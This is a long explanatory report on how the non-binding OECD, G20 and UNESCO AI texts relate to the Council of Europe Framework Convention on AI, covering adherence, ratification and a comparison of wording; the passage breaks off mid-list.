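# From the OECD AI Principles to the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI

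## The organisations, the instruments and what makes a rule binding

The Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is the first international treaty on artificial intelligence (AI). It opened for signature on 5 September 2024 but is not yet in force. A state that joins is legally bound to keep its public authorities' use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and to address in some way the risks that private companies' AI creates. As a framework convention, it sets general duties and leaves the detail to national law or to later instruments such as protocols, which are supplementary treaties that bind only those that accept them.

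The Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI followed several non-binding texts. In May 2019 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) adopted a set of AI principles. A month later the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, welcomed principles drawn from them. In 2021 the members of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI. Lawyers call such texts soft law. Governments agree on them and expect one another (or companies) to follow them, but nobody has a legal duty to do so. Hard law is legally binding, and includes statutes and treaties in force for the states that have ratified them. Hardening is the process by which the content of a non-binding text becomes legally binding. International AI rules appear to have hardened between 2019 and 2024.

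If the non-binding OECD AI Principles helped lead to the Council of Europe's binding Framework Convention, that matters outside human rights law. Governments and AI companies have also made non-binding promises about the most capable AI systems, such as to test them for dangerous abilities before release, and an optimist may hope that a treaty will follow those promises too. How far the comparison holds depends a good deal on who wrote each text and what it obliged anyone to do.

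### Four organisations

The OECD is an economic body based in Paris. Article 1 of its *Text of the Convention on the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development* (1960) lists its aims as growth, employment and world trade. Twenty countries founded it, and by May 2026 it had 38 members in Europe, the Americas and the Asia-Pacific region, with eight more countries in accession talks. China, India and Russia are not members. Non-members can still sign up to an OECD recommendation. On the day it adopted the AI principles, the OECD (2019) announced that its 36 members at the time had signed up to them, along with Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania.

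The G20 is a looser body, with no founding treaty, no permanent secretariat and no power to make law. Its members are nineteen countries, the European Union and, since 2023, the African Union. Their leaders meet once a year and publish a declaration. The G20 extended the reach of the OECD's work on AI because it includes China, India and Russia, which are not OECD members.

UNESCO's reach is wider still, because the *Constitution of the United Nations Educational Scientific and Cultural Organization* (2022) gives any member of the United Nations the right to join. It also forbids the organisation to intervene in matters that fall essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction. UNESCO's General Conference, where all members have a seat, can adopt both recommendations and treaties.

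The Council of Europe, founded in 1949 and based in Strasbourg, has 46 member states and exists to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. All its members have joined the European Convention on Human Rights, and the European Court of Human Rights hears complaints against them. The Council's governing body is the Committee of Ministers, made up of the members' foreign ministers. Treaties are its main tool. It drafts them, and each state then decides for itself whether to join. Nor do its treaties have to stay in Europe: eleven states that are not members, among them the United States, Japan, Canada and Israel, took part in negotiating the AI convention, according to the explanatory report by the Council of Europe (2024). (An explanatory report is the official commentary that accompanies a Council of Europe treaty. It helps in reading the treaty but is not an authoritative interpretation.)

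The Council of Europe is separate from the European Union. The EU is a union of 27 states with its own legislature, and many of its laws bind people and companies directly. All 27 belong to the Council of Europe, as do the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Norway, Türkiye and Ukraine, which are not in the EU. The EU has its own AI statute, the AI Act of 2024. It is not a member of the Council of Europe, but it can sign the Council's treaties, and it signed the Framework Convention on AI on the first day. Eunews reported that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, greeted the signing with a post saying that the AI Act "goes global". That may be fair as a political claim, but it is legally wrong, because a country such as Japan can join the convention without accepting any of the AI Act.

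### What each kind of text obliges a government to do

Under Article 5 of its founding treaty, the OECD may take decisions that bind its members, make recommendations to them, or enter into agreements with members and non-members. The AI principles are a recommendation, so governments that could have bound themselves in 2019 chose not to. The OECD describes its recommendations as not legally binding. They are a political commitment, and adhering governments are expected to do their best to carry them out.

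An OECD recommendation has little legal effect. According to *The Legal Effects of the OECD Commentary as a Non Binding Recommendation* (2010), it obliges member states to examine whether its measures are opportune, but they may then do nothing. The same study notes that binding decisions remain rare, so choosing a recommendation for AI was ordinary OECD practice and not a sign of unusual caution. Decisions and recommendations both need the mutual agreement of the members. A member that dislikes a text can abstain, in which case the others can still adopt it, but it does not apply to the abstainer.

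A G20 declaration has even less legal backing, because the G20 has no founding treaty to give it legal effect. In paragraph 12 of the 2019 declaration, published in the Japan Times as *Full text G20 Osaka leaders declaration* (2019), the leaders "commit to a human-centered approach to AI" but only "welcome the non-binding G20 AI Principles". The G20 Research Group, which keeps a numbered list of the promises G20 leaders make, lists the sentence as a commitment but puts the clause about the principles in square brackets. A declaration does carry the public word of heads of government, which they can renew. Digital Policy Alert's *G20 Leaders adopted Declaration in South Africa Summit* (2025) records that G20 leaders reaffirmed the AI principles in South Africa on 22 November 2025.

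UNESCO recommendations come with more procedure. Article IV of UNESCO's constitution lets the General Conference adopt a recommendation by simple majority, while a treaty needs two thirds. Each member state must then submit the text to the authorities competent under its own law within a year of the end of the session. Members must also report periodically on the action they have taken on recommendations and treaties, a duty that already appears in Article VIII of a 1947 printing held by the National Library of New Zealand. A government can disregard every paragraph of the recommendation on AI ethics without breaking international law, but it breaches the constitution it accepted on joining if it never submits the text to its authorities or refuses to report. The Right to Education Initiative's *UNESCO instruments* describes a political and moral obligation to carry out the agency's recommendations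 on education, a stronger duty than the OECD attaches to its own recommendations.

A treaty differs from all of these because a state consents to it as law. Once the treaty is in force for that state, failing to carry it out is a breach, and the other Parties (the states, or the EU, for which the treaty is in force) are entitled to complain. That is enough to make the treaty binding, even if no court will enforce it and the state can leave. Under the AI convention, Parties settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice, and any Party can withdraw on a little over three months' notice.

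Hard law also has a drawback in a field that moves as fast as AI, because it is slow to change. In 2023 the OECD wanted a new definition of an AI system, partly to cover systems that generate text and images. According to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the responsible committee approved a draft on 16 October and the OECD Council adopted it on 8 November, just over three weeks later. An amendment to the AI convention, by contrast, needs the approval of the Committee of Ministers and then acceptance by every Party, so one reluctant parliament could delay it for years. It takes effect thirty days after the last Party accepts it.

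### From signature to entry into force

Norway signed the AI convention on 5 September 2024. Its signature expressed support for the text and an intention to proceed towards ratification, but did not oblige Norway to carry out the convention. Under the general law of treaties, however, a signatory must not defeat a treaty's purpose in the meantime. Ratification is the formal act by which a signatory consents to be bound. In most democracies, parliament has to approve it first. The government then deposits a document with the Secretary General of the Council of Europe.

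Even then Norway might have to wait, because Article 30 requires five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, before the convention can bind anyone. The convention then enters into force, meaning it becomes binding on those that have ratified it, on the first day of the month after a further three months have passed. If Norway supplied the fifth ratification on 10 January 2027, the three months would end on 10 April, and the convention would enter into force for Norway and the other four on 1 May.

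Only the EU had ratified the convention by 23 October 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* page. The European Parliament gave its consent in 2026 by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Despite that headline, the vote cleared the way for ratification, not signature, as the EU had already signed in 2024. The Council of Europe (2026) announced the ratification on 15 May 2026, at a meeting of the Committee of Ministers in Chișinău, Moldova. Because the EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, its ratification counts towards the five required for entry into force but not towards the three that must come from member states.

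The main dates are these:

| Date | Event | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2019 | The OECD Council adopts its recommendation on AI | Political commitment, not binding |
| 8–9 June 2019 | G20 ministers back principles drawn from the OECD text | Not binding |
| 28–29 June 2019 | G20 leaders welcome the principles in Osaka | Not binding |
| 23 November 2021 | UNESCO's members adopt the recommendation on the ethics of AI | Content not binding; members must report on what they do |
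| 17 May 2024 | The Committee of Ministers adopts the convention | Text final; binds no state yet |
| 5 September 2024 | The convention opens for signature in Vilnius | Signatories not yet bound to carry it out |
| 15 May 2026 | The EU ratifies | First of the five ratifications needed |

### Promises about the most capable systems

A frontier-risk commitment is a promise by a government or company about severe risks from the most capable AI systems. For example, a company might promise that if tests show a new model could give real help to someone building a biological weapon, the company will hold the model back until it has safeguards that work. The test result is a trigger, a condition agreed in advance that brings a duty into effect.

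If a bank's AI system discriminates by turning down women for loans more often than men with the same finances, a victim can complain, a regulator can examine past decisions, and in many countries an older law already forbids what the bank did. Privacy works in much the same way. The explanatory report to the Council of Europe convention gives lending decisions as an example of AI use, alongside recruitment, welfare benefits and policing, and states explicitly that the convention is not meant to create new human rights. The drafters could take duties that states already had and apply them to a new technology.

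Someone drafting a rule on frontier risk has much less existing law to draw on. The harm may never have happened before, and if it is large enough, compensation afterwards is not worth much. So the rule has to apply before the harm occurs, based on a measurement, and states would first have to agree on what to measure and how much is too much. Human rights law sets no numerical limit on how dangerous a model may be. The rule would also fall on a handful of companies and the few states that host them, each of which would worry about rivals that had not signed. And it would have to cover systems still under development, whereas Article 3 of the convention excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

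### Influence, success, repeatability

The optimist's story contains three claims, and each could be true while the others are false.

One claim is that the OECD, G20 and UNESCO texts helped to produce the treaty. The order of events is poor evidence for this, because governments were worrying about AI in several places at once. The Council of Europe's own Committee of Ministers issued a declaration on the manipulative power of algorithms on 13 February 2019, three months before the OECD adopted its principles. A phrase in the convention that appeared first in an earlier text and nowhere in the Council's own older work would be better evidence, as would negotiating papers in which delegates relied on the earlier texts to settle a dispute. The claim is weaker if the shared ideas came from human rights law that all the drafters already knew. The non-binding texts may also have shaped the treaty's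 vocabulary but not the decision to have a treaty, and the optimist's argument requires that they influenced the decision.

Whether the convention is a success depends on how success is measured. The easiest test is whether states agreed on a text, which they did in May 2024. A harder one is whether the treaty enters into force. On the day of signing, Marija Pejčinović Burić, then Secretary General of the Council of Europe, hoped that ratifications would quickly bring this about, Eunews reported. More than two years later, the convention is still four ratifications short. The hardest test is whether governments and companies change what they do, and here even a large number of ratifications could be misleading. Many of the convention's articles require a Party to "adopt or maintain" measures, and the explanatory report confirms that existing laws may be enough. The EU has declared that it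 will apply the convention to private companies through the AI Act, which it passed before signing the convention. Ratification by states that then change nothing would count against success, while new statutes, oversight bodies with real powers, or a person obtaining a remedy that was not available before would count in its favour.

Repeatability, the claim that frontier-risk commitments could take the same route to a treaty, is the hardest of the three to test because nobody has yet tried. Some of the evidence must come from whether companies kept their existing commitments when doing so was expensive, and whether governments have moved towards common tests and thresholds. Treaties on other dangerous technologies are also relevant, especially any that restrained states before a disaster rather than after one. The claim would be weaker if companies loosened their promises under competition,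 or if the states that host the leading developers refused to be bound. It would be weakest if the convention proved easy to agree because it required little that was new, since its history would then be a poor guide to a treaty that had to require much more.

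## The OECD, G20 and UNESCO texts and what governments did with them

If the non-binding texts helped produce a treaty, they should contain material a treaty could use, and governments should have acted on them. The OECD's principles are the best place to look for evidence of both, because the G20 adopted nearly all of them and the OECD has recorded what governments did next.

### How the OECD wrote its principles

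The OECD held a forum on AI in 2016 and a conference in 2017. In May 2018 its committee on digital policy agreed to set up an expert group to work out what principles might lead people to trust and adopt AI. The group had more than fifty members from governments, companies, trade unions, universities and campaign groups, and met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. The committee turned the group's final paper into a draft, approved it at a special meeting in mid-March, and sent it to ministers, who adopted it on 22 May 2019.

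That was quick for 36 governments. It probably helped that the text would not be binding and that companies and unions had already debated it in the expert group.

Forty-two countries signed up to the OECD recommendation on the first day. By December 2023 all 38 OECD members had signed up, along with eight non-members: Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Malta, Peru, Romania, Singapore and Ukraine. The EU's adherence had brought the total to 47 by May 2024, when the OECD (2024) announced a revision of the text. Saudi Arabia joined in June 2025, according to Saudi Gazette's *In a boost with global standard, Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation* (2025). That should bring the total to 48, but the total on the OECD's overview page was still 47 in January 2026.

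No African country was among the first 42 to adhere to the OECD principles, and by the end of 2023 Egypt was the only one that had. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, object that the principles are gaining momentum without most of the Global Majority. They use this term for the countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and Oceania that have been economically and socially marginalised. The objection matters for the history of the treaty because wide use of the OECD's wording among rich democracies is weak evidence that the rest of the world agrees with it.

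### Ten principles, half of them about getting more AI

The first half of the recommendation contains five principles for what the OECD calls AI actors, the organisations and people who build or run AI systems. A hospital that uses a system to decide which X-rays a doctor reads first is an AI actor.

- Under the principle of inclusive growth and well-being, the system should benefit people and the planet, and should help to narrow inequalities.
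- Under the principle on the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, it should respect patients' privacy and not discriminate among them, and a person should be able to oversee it.
- Transparency means telling patients that AI is involved, and giving anyone it harms enough information to challenge the result.
- Robustness, security and safety means that the system should work properly in normal use and under foreseeable misuse.
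- Accountability makes the developer and the hospital answerable for it, each according to its role, and requires records of the data and decisions behind it.

None of this is controversial, and the qualifications make it easier to accept. The hospital should explain where its data came from "where feasible and useful", and its safeguards should be appropriate to the context and consistent with the state of the art. The recommendation does not ban any use of AI outright, so a government would have to decide for itself whether a particular system was acceptable.

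The second half recommends that governments fund AI research, make data and computing power available, adapt their rules so that trustworthy systems can move from the laboratory into use, train people and protect workers who lose their jobs, and cooperate with other countries on standards and measurement. A government that only wanted a bigger AI industry would do much of this anyway, so one that reports it is implementing the OECD principles may mean that it has restrained AI or that it has funded more of it.

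### The revisions of 2023 and 2024

The recommendation originally defined an AI system as one that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for a given set of human-defined objectives. This definition fitted a program that scores loan applications better than it fitted a chatbot, because an essay or a picture is not obviously a prediction, a recommendation or a decision, and nobody writes down a complete list of objectives for a system that learns from billions of sentences.

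The November 2023 revision dealt with both problems. Objectives may now be explicit or implicit, and a system counts as AI if it infers from its input how to generate outputs, which now include "content". The new definition also allows for systems that keep changing after release. Drafters at the EU and the Council of Europe were waiting for the revision, and the AI Act and the convention both adopted the updated definition.

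The May 2024 revision changed more of the OECD Principles, but most of the changes were smaller. Ministers added references to misinformation, environmental sustainability, deliberate and accidental misuse, and the need for countries' rules to work together. They also moved the text on risk management into the principle on accountability and called on companies to cooperate with their suppliers and users in managing risk.

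One addition is close to the concerns behind frontier-risk commitments. If a system risks causing undue harm or shows "undesired behaviour", people should be able to override it, repair it or shut it down safely. This reads like a response to systems that might escape their operators' control. But the recommendation calls for mechanisms to do this only "as appropriate", and it sets no pre-release test and no level of danger at which a developer must stop. The G7's code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, agreed a few months earlier, is more specific.

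Neither revision made the duties firmer.

### What the leaders endorsed at Osaka

The G20's digital and trade ministers met in Tsukuba, Japan, less than three weeks after the OECD adopted its recommendation. In their statement, they said they were committed to a human-centred approach to AI, "guided by" principles drawn from the OECD text. They attached these principles as an annex and labelled them non-binding. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications presents this as the G20's first agreement on AI principles in its *Result of the G20 Ibaraki-Tsukuba Ministerial Meeting on Trade and Digital Economy*.

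In the annex, the G20 governments "support" the OECD's five principles for AI actors but only "take note of" its five recommendations to governments themselves. In diplomatic language, taking note of a text means acknowledging it without approving it.

The leaders' "welcome" at Osaka three weeks later was weaker than the ministers' wording, because a leader can welcome a set of principles without being guided by it. In the copy of the declaration that the G20 (2024) republished, the passage is in a paragraph that opens with innovation and support for regulatory sandboxes, which let companies test new products under a regulator's supervision. The leaders presented AI as a driving force for sustainable development, and trust as a way to realise its potential. The *ITUC/TUAC assessment of the G20 Summit in Osaka*, from international trade union bodies, observes that the declaration does not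 go into the specifics of the principles, but also calls the endorsement an important outcome to track.

Six G20 countries had not signed the OECD recommendation when their leaders endorsed principles drawn from it: China, India, Indonesia, Russia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. Those leaders, including Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin, accepted an annex that contains the OECD's sentence on respect for the rule of law, human rights and democratic values.

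That endorsement carries little weight, because the annex defines none of these values and no body checks whether anyone has honoured them. China also gave up little by endorsing the text, because an expert committee under its science ministry published its own principles on 17 June, between the two G20 meetings, and these too called for fairness, privacy and safety. The Osaka text does show that China and Russia were willing to discuss AI in shared terms as long as this committed them to nothing. Neither took part when the Council of Europe's committee negotiated its treaty from 2022 to 2024, so the broad agreement of 2019 did not carry over into binding law.

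In 2020, under Saudi Arabia's presidency, the ministers supported both halves of the OECD text, including the recommendations to governments that they had only noted in 2019. In their statement, carried in Eye of Riyadh's *G20 Digital Economy Ministers agree to realize digital technologies*, each country also undertook to advance the principles "in accordance with national priorities", which lets each government decide what that involves. The ministers attached a list of examples of national policies as a first step.

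### What UNESCO added

UNESCO worked more slowly and produced a longer, more demanding text. Its members asked for a recommendation on AI ethics in November 2019. A group of 24 experts wrote a first version in 2020, which UNESCO put out for public comment. Government representatives negotiated the text from April to June 2021, and the General Conference adopted it that November, when UNESCO's 193 members included China and Russia.

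The United States had no vote on the UNESCO recommendation because it had left the organization at the end of 2018 and returned only in July 2023. In July 2025 it announced that it would leave again. Under UNESCO's constitution, a withdrawal takes effect at the end of the year after the notice, so the country is still a member in early December 2026 and will leave on 31 December. It is home to most of the companies building the most capable AI systems, and once it leaves it will no longer have a duty to report to UNESCO.

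The UNESCO recommendation is based on four values: human rights and dignity, a flourishing environment, diversity and inclusion, and peaceful and just societies. Many of its ten principles are close to the OECD's. It differs more in its eleven policy areas, where it advises governments on impact assessment, governance, data, development aid, the environment, gender, culture, education and research, communication, work and health.

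The UNESCO recommendation uses its extra length to give officials more guidance they can act on, for example on gender. In *The Gender Code*, Cupać (2025) compared how international AI texts treat women and found that the OECD recommendation mentions gender once, in a list of inequalities to be reduced. The G20 annex repeats that mention, although the ministers' statement it is attached to has more on digital skills for women and girls. UNESCO's recommendation has a chapter on gender, under which governments should ensure that AI does not widen the pay gap or repeat stereotypes, and should help women to start businesses and take part in every stage of building AI systems. As Cupać puts it, this leaves less room for interpretation.

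UNESCO's members also agreed, in paragraph 26, that nobody should use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. Social scoring means rating people on their behaviour or character and then treating them better or worse, often in an unrelated part of life. The members also agreed that, as a rule, people should not hand life-and-death decisions to AI systems, and that states should not give those systems legal personality, which would let a company blame its software for harm. The OECD recommendation has no equivalent provisions.

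Part of UNESCO's flat prohibition is also law in Europe, where the AI Act bans some forms of social scoring. The European Commission proposed that ban in April 2021, while UNESCO's members were still negotiating their text, so the dates do not show whether either draft borrowed from the other.

China, which runs one of the largest camera networks in the world, joined the consensus on the recommendation even though paragraph 26 rejects mass surveillance. It could do so because the recommendation does not define the term and is not binding. In a treaty, the same sentence would have raised much harder questions, such as whether it covered face recognition at a railway station or the bulk interception that several Western intelligence agencies carry out. The most demanding sentences in soft law may be there because they bind no one, so they may be a poor guide to what the same governments would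 accept as binding law.

### What governments reported to the OECD

When ministers adopted the recommendation, they told the digital policy committee to report back within five years. The OECD presented the report to ministers in May 2024, and it remains the fullest account of what governments have done with the principles (OECD, 2024). The next report is not due until 2029.

Most of the evidence on what governments did comes from an OECD database. Twice a year the OECD invites a contact person in each participating government to list its AI policies, with details such as budgets and target groups. By January 2024 the database held 1,020 initiatives from 70 jurisdictions, including 850 from the EU and the 46 countries that had by then signed up to the recommendation. Forty-one of those countries had a national AI strategy and three more were writing one, whereas only a few countries anywhere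 had one in 2017. The OECD concluded that governments were implementing the recommendation. An earlier OECD stocktake, covering policies reported up to May 2023, drew on the same database.

These figures show that governments became much more active on AI, but they are weaker evidence that the OECD's principles caused the increase. Some of the OECD's own examples are consistent with the principles but predate them. As evidence that countries are building up skills, the report cites Canada's national AI strategy from 2017 and Germany's from 2018. Under international cooperation, it lists the Partnership on AI, which technology companies founded in 2016.

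The count also gives a statute the same weight as a training course. The report includes Korea's AI ethics textbooks for schoolchildren and a Singaporean guide to redesigning jobs. It also cites, more than once, President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked on his first day back in office in January 2025. A list of what governments have launched shows little about what lasted or worked, and the OECD acknowledged that arrangements for monitoring and evaluating national strategies were still rare.

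In December 2023, the OECD sent government delegates a questionnaire to learn more about the difficulties governments faced. Most respondents found the principles useful, but some did not know how to turn such general language into practical measures, and others lacked money or technical knowledge. The report does not give the number of replies for these findings, only words such as "most", "several" and "some". It does give numbers for two other findings. Only seven respondents out of 46 countries support the finding that most adherents saw cyberattacks and disinformation as the main risks of advanced AI, and seventeen support the matching finding about opportunities.

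The critical answers are more useful than the favourable ones, because a government gains nothing by telling the OECD that its principles are hard to apply. Several delegates added that the principles might not be enough and that regulation would also be needed. One wanted more work on whether the principles could deal with the risks of frontier systems. These answers modestly support the idea that soft law leads to hard law, since governments that had tried the principles were asking for something stronger. But the treaty negotiations were almost over by then, so the answers cannot explain why the negotiations began.

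The OECD has since tried to address the complaint about vagueness. Its *AI Risk & Accountability* page lists February 2026 guidance for companies on checking their AI for risks, and a June toolkit to help governments turn the principles into policy.

### An index and a self-assessment

The newest attempt to measure progress is the OECD.AI Index, published in 2026. The OECD (2026) built it from 28 indicators, using estimates where a country had no data. An expert group met eight times over two years to design it. An earlier version of the OECD's *AI Index* page lists informing the 2024 review of the principles among the index's aims, but the index came out too late for that.

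Unlike a list of policies, the OECD's index lets researchers compare countries on the same scale. Its five components follow the five recommendations to governments, on matters such as research funding, computing and skills. The five principles about rights, transparency, safety and accountability have no component of their own, so a country could score well by investing heavily in AI while its police used the technology in ways the principles discourage. The OECD itself warns in its notes that the index gives no absolute measure of implementation and should not be used as a ranking. The index currently covers only OECD members, which leaves out the countries whose practice is hardest to see from outside.

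UNESCO's main tool is its readiness assessment. With UNESCO's help, a government answers a long set of questions about its laws, social conditions, economy, research and education, and technical infrastructure. UNESCO then publishes a country report. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group, counts the assessments as progress. Its *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* reports that many countries had carried one out by the end of 2024, but the summary gives no figure.

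UNESCO's readiness assessment measures whether a country is prepared to govern AI, not whether it obeys the recommendation. Saudi Arabia completed its assessment, which UNESCO published in December 2024. Saudi Gazette listed it among the kingdom's achievements, along with third place in the OECD's policy observatory, but did not explain what the place was for. Such a report can reveal a missing data protection law or a shortage of trained officials, which may be very useful to a ministry starting from nothing, but it would not reveal whether the state was scoring its citizens.

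UNESCO members must report on how they have acted on its recommendations. These reports have a similar limit, because each government writes its own. They can be trusted for facts that outsiders can check, such as the passing of a law, but are least reliable where the recommendation is strictest.

### Would governments have acted anyway?

The OECD principles clearly influenced some governments. Italy, Korea, Lithuania and Türkiye told the OECD that they had built the principles into their national strategies. Denmark and Ireland put them into guidance for public bodies, and Mexico used them when it issued recommendations on personal data in AI. Israel and the United Kingdom wrote national principles that closely resemble the OECD's. This is better evidence of influence than a count of initiatives, because a government that borrows a list of principles must have read it. But it shows only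 where the wording came from. Korea might well have written a strategy anyway and taken its list of values from somewhere else.

In a rough comparison using the OECD's own figures, the 46 adherents and the EU reported about 18 initiatives each, while the other 23 jurisdictions in the database reported about seven each. Signing up may not explain the difference. Adherents are mostly rich countries with large research budgets, and they have more officials to fill in the OECD's survey, so they would probably have reported more policies than the others even without the recommendation.

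Governments do not need to join the OECD recommendation before they start making AI policy. Okolo and Raji count thirteen African countries that had an AI strategy or a draft of one by July 2025, and only Egypt had adhered to the recommendation. The African Union's continental strategy, adopted in 2024, also takes a partly different approach, treating threats to African values, such as the erosion of native knowledge and cultural identity, as a separate category of risk. The thirteen governments may still have learned from the OECD recommendation, or from UNESCO's, which all of them had accepted as UNESCO members.

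No published study appears to separate the effect of these texts from what governments would have done without them. Such a study would be very hard to do for UNESCO's recommendation, since almost every country adopted it on the same day, leaving very few for comparison. The OECD principles are more promising to study because Egypt, Singapore, Ukraine and Saudi Arabia all joined later than the first 42 countries. A researcher could check whether their policies changed afterwards in ways that those of similar countries did not.

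When Saudi Arabia signed the recommendation in 2025, it already had a personal data law, guidelines on generative AI for officials and for the public, and guidelines on deepfakes. If governments tend to sign once their policies already fit, such a study would find a correlation between signing and policy even where the recommendation has changed nothing.

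## Which wording passed into the convention, and from where

Influence is easier to trace in a treaty than in a national AI strategy, because readers can compare the treaty's wording with earlier texts. Some of the convention's wording comes from the OECD and a good deal comes from the Council of Europe's own older treaties, but very little clearly comes from UNESCO.

### The definition

Article 2 of the convention is nearly identical to the definition of an AI system that the OECD (2023) adopted on 8 November 2023. Both give the same four examples of outputs in the same order, and both end with a sentence on how systems differ in autonomy and in how far they adapt after deployment. The only change in wording is that outputs "can influence" physical or virtual environments in the OECD definition and "may influence" them in Article 2. This change probably doesn't affect which systems are covered.

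The drafters acknowledge in the Council of Europe's explanatory report that they borrowed the OECD's text. They chose it partly for the quality of the work behind it and partly so that countries and treaties would use the same terms.

The negotiating committee had alternatives to the OECD definition. UNESCO's *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2021) avoids a single definition, on the ground that it would have to change with the technology, and describes systems that process information in a way that "resembles intelligent behaviour". Article 2 uses none of that language. The committee also had its own definition. In January 2023 the Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) defined AI as an "algorithmic system" using methods from statistics or mathematics. The Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of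 the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) kept that approach in July. The committee's draft of 18 December 2023, published forty days after the OECD revised its definition, uses the OECD definition instead. The committee's decision to drop its own wording so soon after the revision is better evidence of influence than the match alone.

### The lifecycle

The convention covers "activities within the lifecycle" of AI systems. Most of its substantive articles repeat this phrase, but no article lists the lifecycle's stages. The drafters give examples in paragraph 15 of the explanatory report, where they credit the OECD's latest work. The OECD revised its list on 3 May 2024, two weeks before the Committee of Ministers adopted the convention.

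| OECD, November 2023 | OECD, May 2024 | Explanatory report |
|---|---|---|
| Design, data and models (a single phase) | Plan and design | Planning and design |
| | Collect and process data | Data collection and processing |
| | Build models or adapt existing ones | Development, including fine-tuning existing models |
| Verification and validation | Test, evaluate, verify and validate | Testing, verification and validation |
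| Deployment | Make available for use or deploy | Supply; deployment (two stages) |
| Operation and monitoring | Operate and monitor | Operation and monitoring |
| No separate phase for retirement | Retire or decommission | Retirement |

The explanatory report is much closer to the OECD's 2024 list than to the 2019 list, which was in force for most of the negotiations. Either the report's drafters saw the revision before the OECD adopted it, or they and the OECD used the same preparatory work. Both explanations are plausible because OECD representatives took part in the negotiations.

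UNESCO defines the AI lifecycle differently, starting with research and including trade, financing and disassembly. The convention's drafters named none of these as examples of lifecycle activities. Listing research would have been awkward, because the convention largely excludes research on systems that nobody can use yet.

On its website, the OECD counts the Council of Europe among the bodies that use its definition and lifecycle. That is fair, although the lifecycle stages appear only in the commentary on the treaty.

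### The principles

The convention's principles are in Articles 7 to 13. The table below compares them with UNESCO's principles and with the OECD's as they stood in November 2023, when the committee was still negotiating. "Strengthened" means that the article is more demanding than the earlier text, and "weakened" that it is less demanding or vaguer. These labels do not reflect the convention's binding force or its restriction to human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

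| Convention | Compared with the OECD | Compared with UNESCO |
|---|---|---|
| Article 7, dignity and autonomy | Strengthened: two words in an OECD list become an article | Weakened: no rule against subordinating people or treating them as objects |
| Article 8, transparency and oversight | Weakened: no list of what people should learn, though identifying AI-generated content is new | Weakened: no access to the reasons for a decision, no rule on life-and-death decisions |
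| Article 9, accountability | Same | Weakened: no mention of audits or whistle-blowers |
| Article 10, equality | Strengthened: overcoming inequality becomes an aim in its own right | Weakened: nothing on sharing AI's benefits with poorer countries |
| Article 11, privacy and data | Strengthened: a list item becomes an article, with safeguards for individuals | Weakened: no privacy impact assessments |
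| Article 12, reliability | Weakened: no mention of safety, robustness or foreseeable misuse | Weakened: no call to prevent and eliminate safety risks |
| Article 13, safe innovation | Strengthened: controlled testing, now under official supervision | No counterpart among the ten principles |
| No article among 7 to 13 | Absent: inclusive growth and sustainable development | Absent: sustainability; proportionality, with its rule against social scoring and mass surveillance |

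Counting the marks would be misleading because the source texts differ in length. Most of UNESCO's principles run to several paragraphs each, while the convention's run to a sentence or two, so nearly every mark in the UNESCO column is "weakened". The OECD's principles are brief, so the convention can more easily go beyond them.

Apart from Article 13, the convention's articles that go further than the OECD principles concern dignity, equality and privacy, which European courts have dealt with for decades. The convention falls furthest short of the OECD principles on safety, where the drafters had much less human rights law to rely on.

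The heading of the OECD's fourth principle is "Robustness, security and safety". An article in the convention's July 2023 draft used the same three nouns in reverse order and obliged states to make sure that adequate requirements were in place. Under the final Article 12, a state takes measures "as appropriate" to promote reliability, and these "could include" requirements on quality and security. The words "safety" and "robustness" appear in the explanatory report, which is not authoritative, but in none of the convention's articles. Article 16 partly makes up for this by obliging states to require tests before a system's first use where appropriate, but it covers only risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

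Dozens of governments had already accepted the OECD's language on safety, and the committee's draft contained similar language, yet the committee settled on weaker wording. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes a treaty will one day contain frontier-risk commitments.

### What the convention adds and what it drops

Article 8 looks vaguer than the OECD's transparency principle partly because the convention puts the detail in other articles. Article 14 covers the information people need to challenge an AI system's results, and Article 15 covers notifying people that they are dealing with an AI system.

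Article 14 also provides for complaints to an authority, which the OECD text does not. Suppose a welfare office's AI system wrongly cuts a man's benefits. Under the OECD principles, he should receive a plain explanation of the factors behind the decision, but the principles do not designate anyone to hear his complaint. Under Article 14, he must have an effective way to complain to a competent authority if the system could significantly affect human rights. Article 15 adds procedural safeguards for people in his position, and the explanatory report gives human review as an example.

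The OECD text also has no equivalent of Article 26, which requires each Party to have at least one body or other mechanism to oversee compliance. That body or mechanism must be independent and have the powers, expertise and resources it needs. UNESCO calls for "appropriate oversight" in its accountability principle but does not specify any of these requirements.

The convention goes further than the OECD recommendation on bans, but not as far as UNESCO's text. Article 16 requires each state to assess whether it needs a moratorium or ban on uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, and the OECD recommendation has no similar provision. UNESCO's text rules out social scoring and mass surveillance, whereas the convention leaves each state to decide whether any use is unacceptable. The convention's preamble opposes "arbitrary or unlawful surveillance",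 which may not cover mass surveillance that national law permits.

The committee considered a ban on social scoring, which appears in the Council of Europe's *Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Even this ban probably did not come from UNESCO. The draft distinguishes between treating people badly in an unrelated context and treating them in a way disproportionate to their behaviour, in almost the same words as the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act.

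Besides the rule on life-and-death decisions, several other parts of the UNESCO text have no article in the convention:

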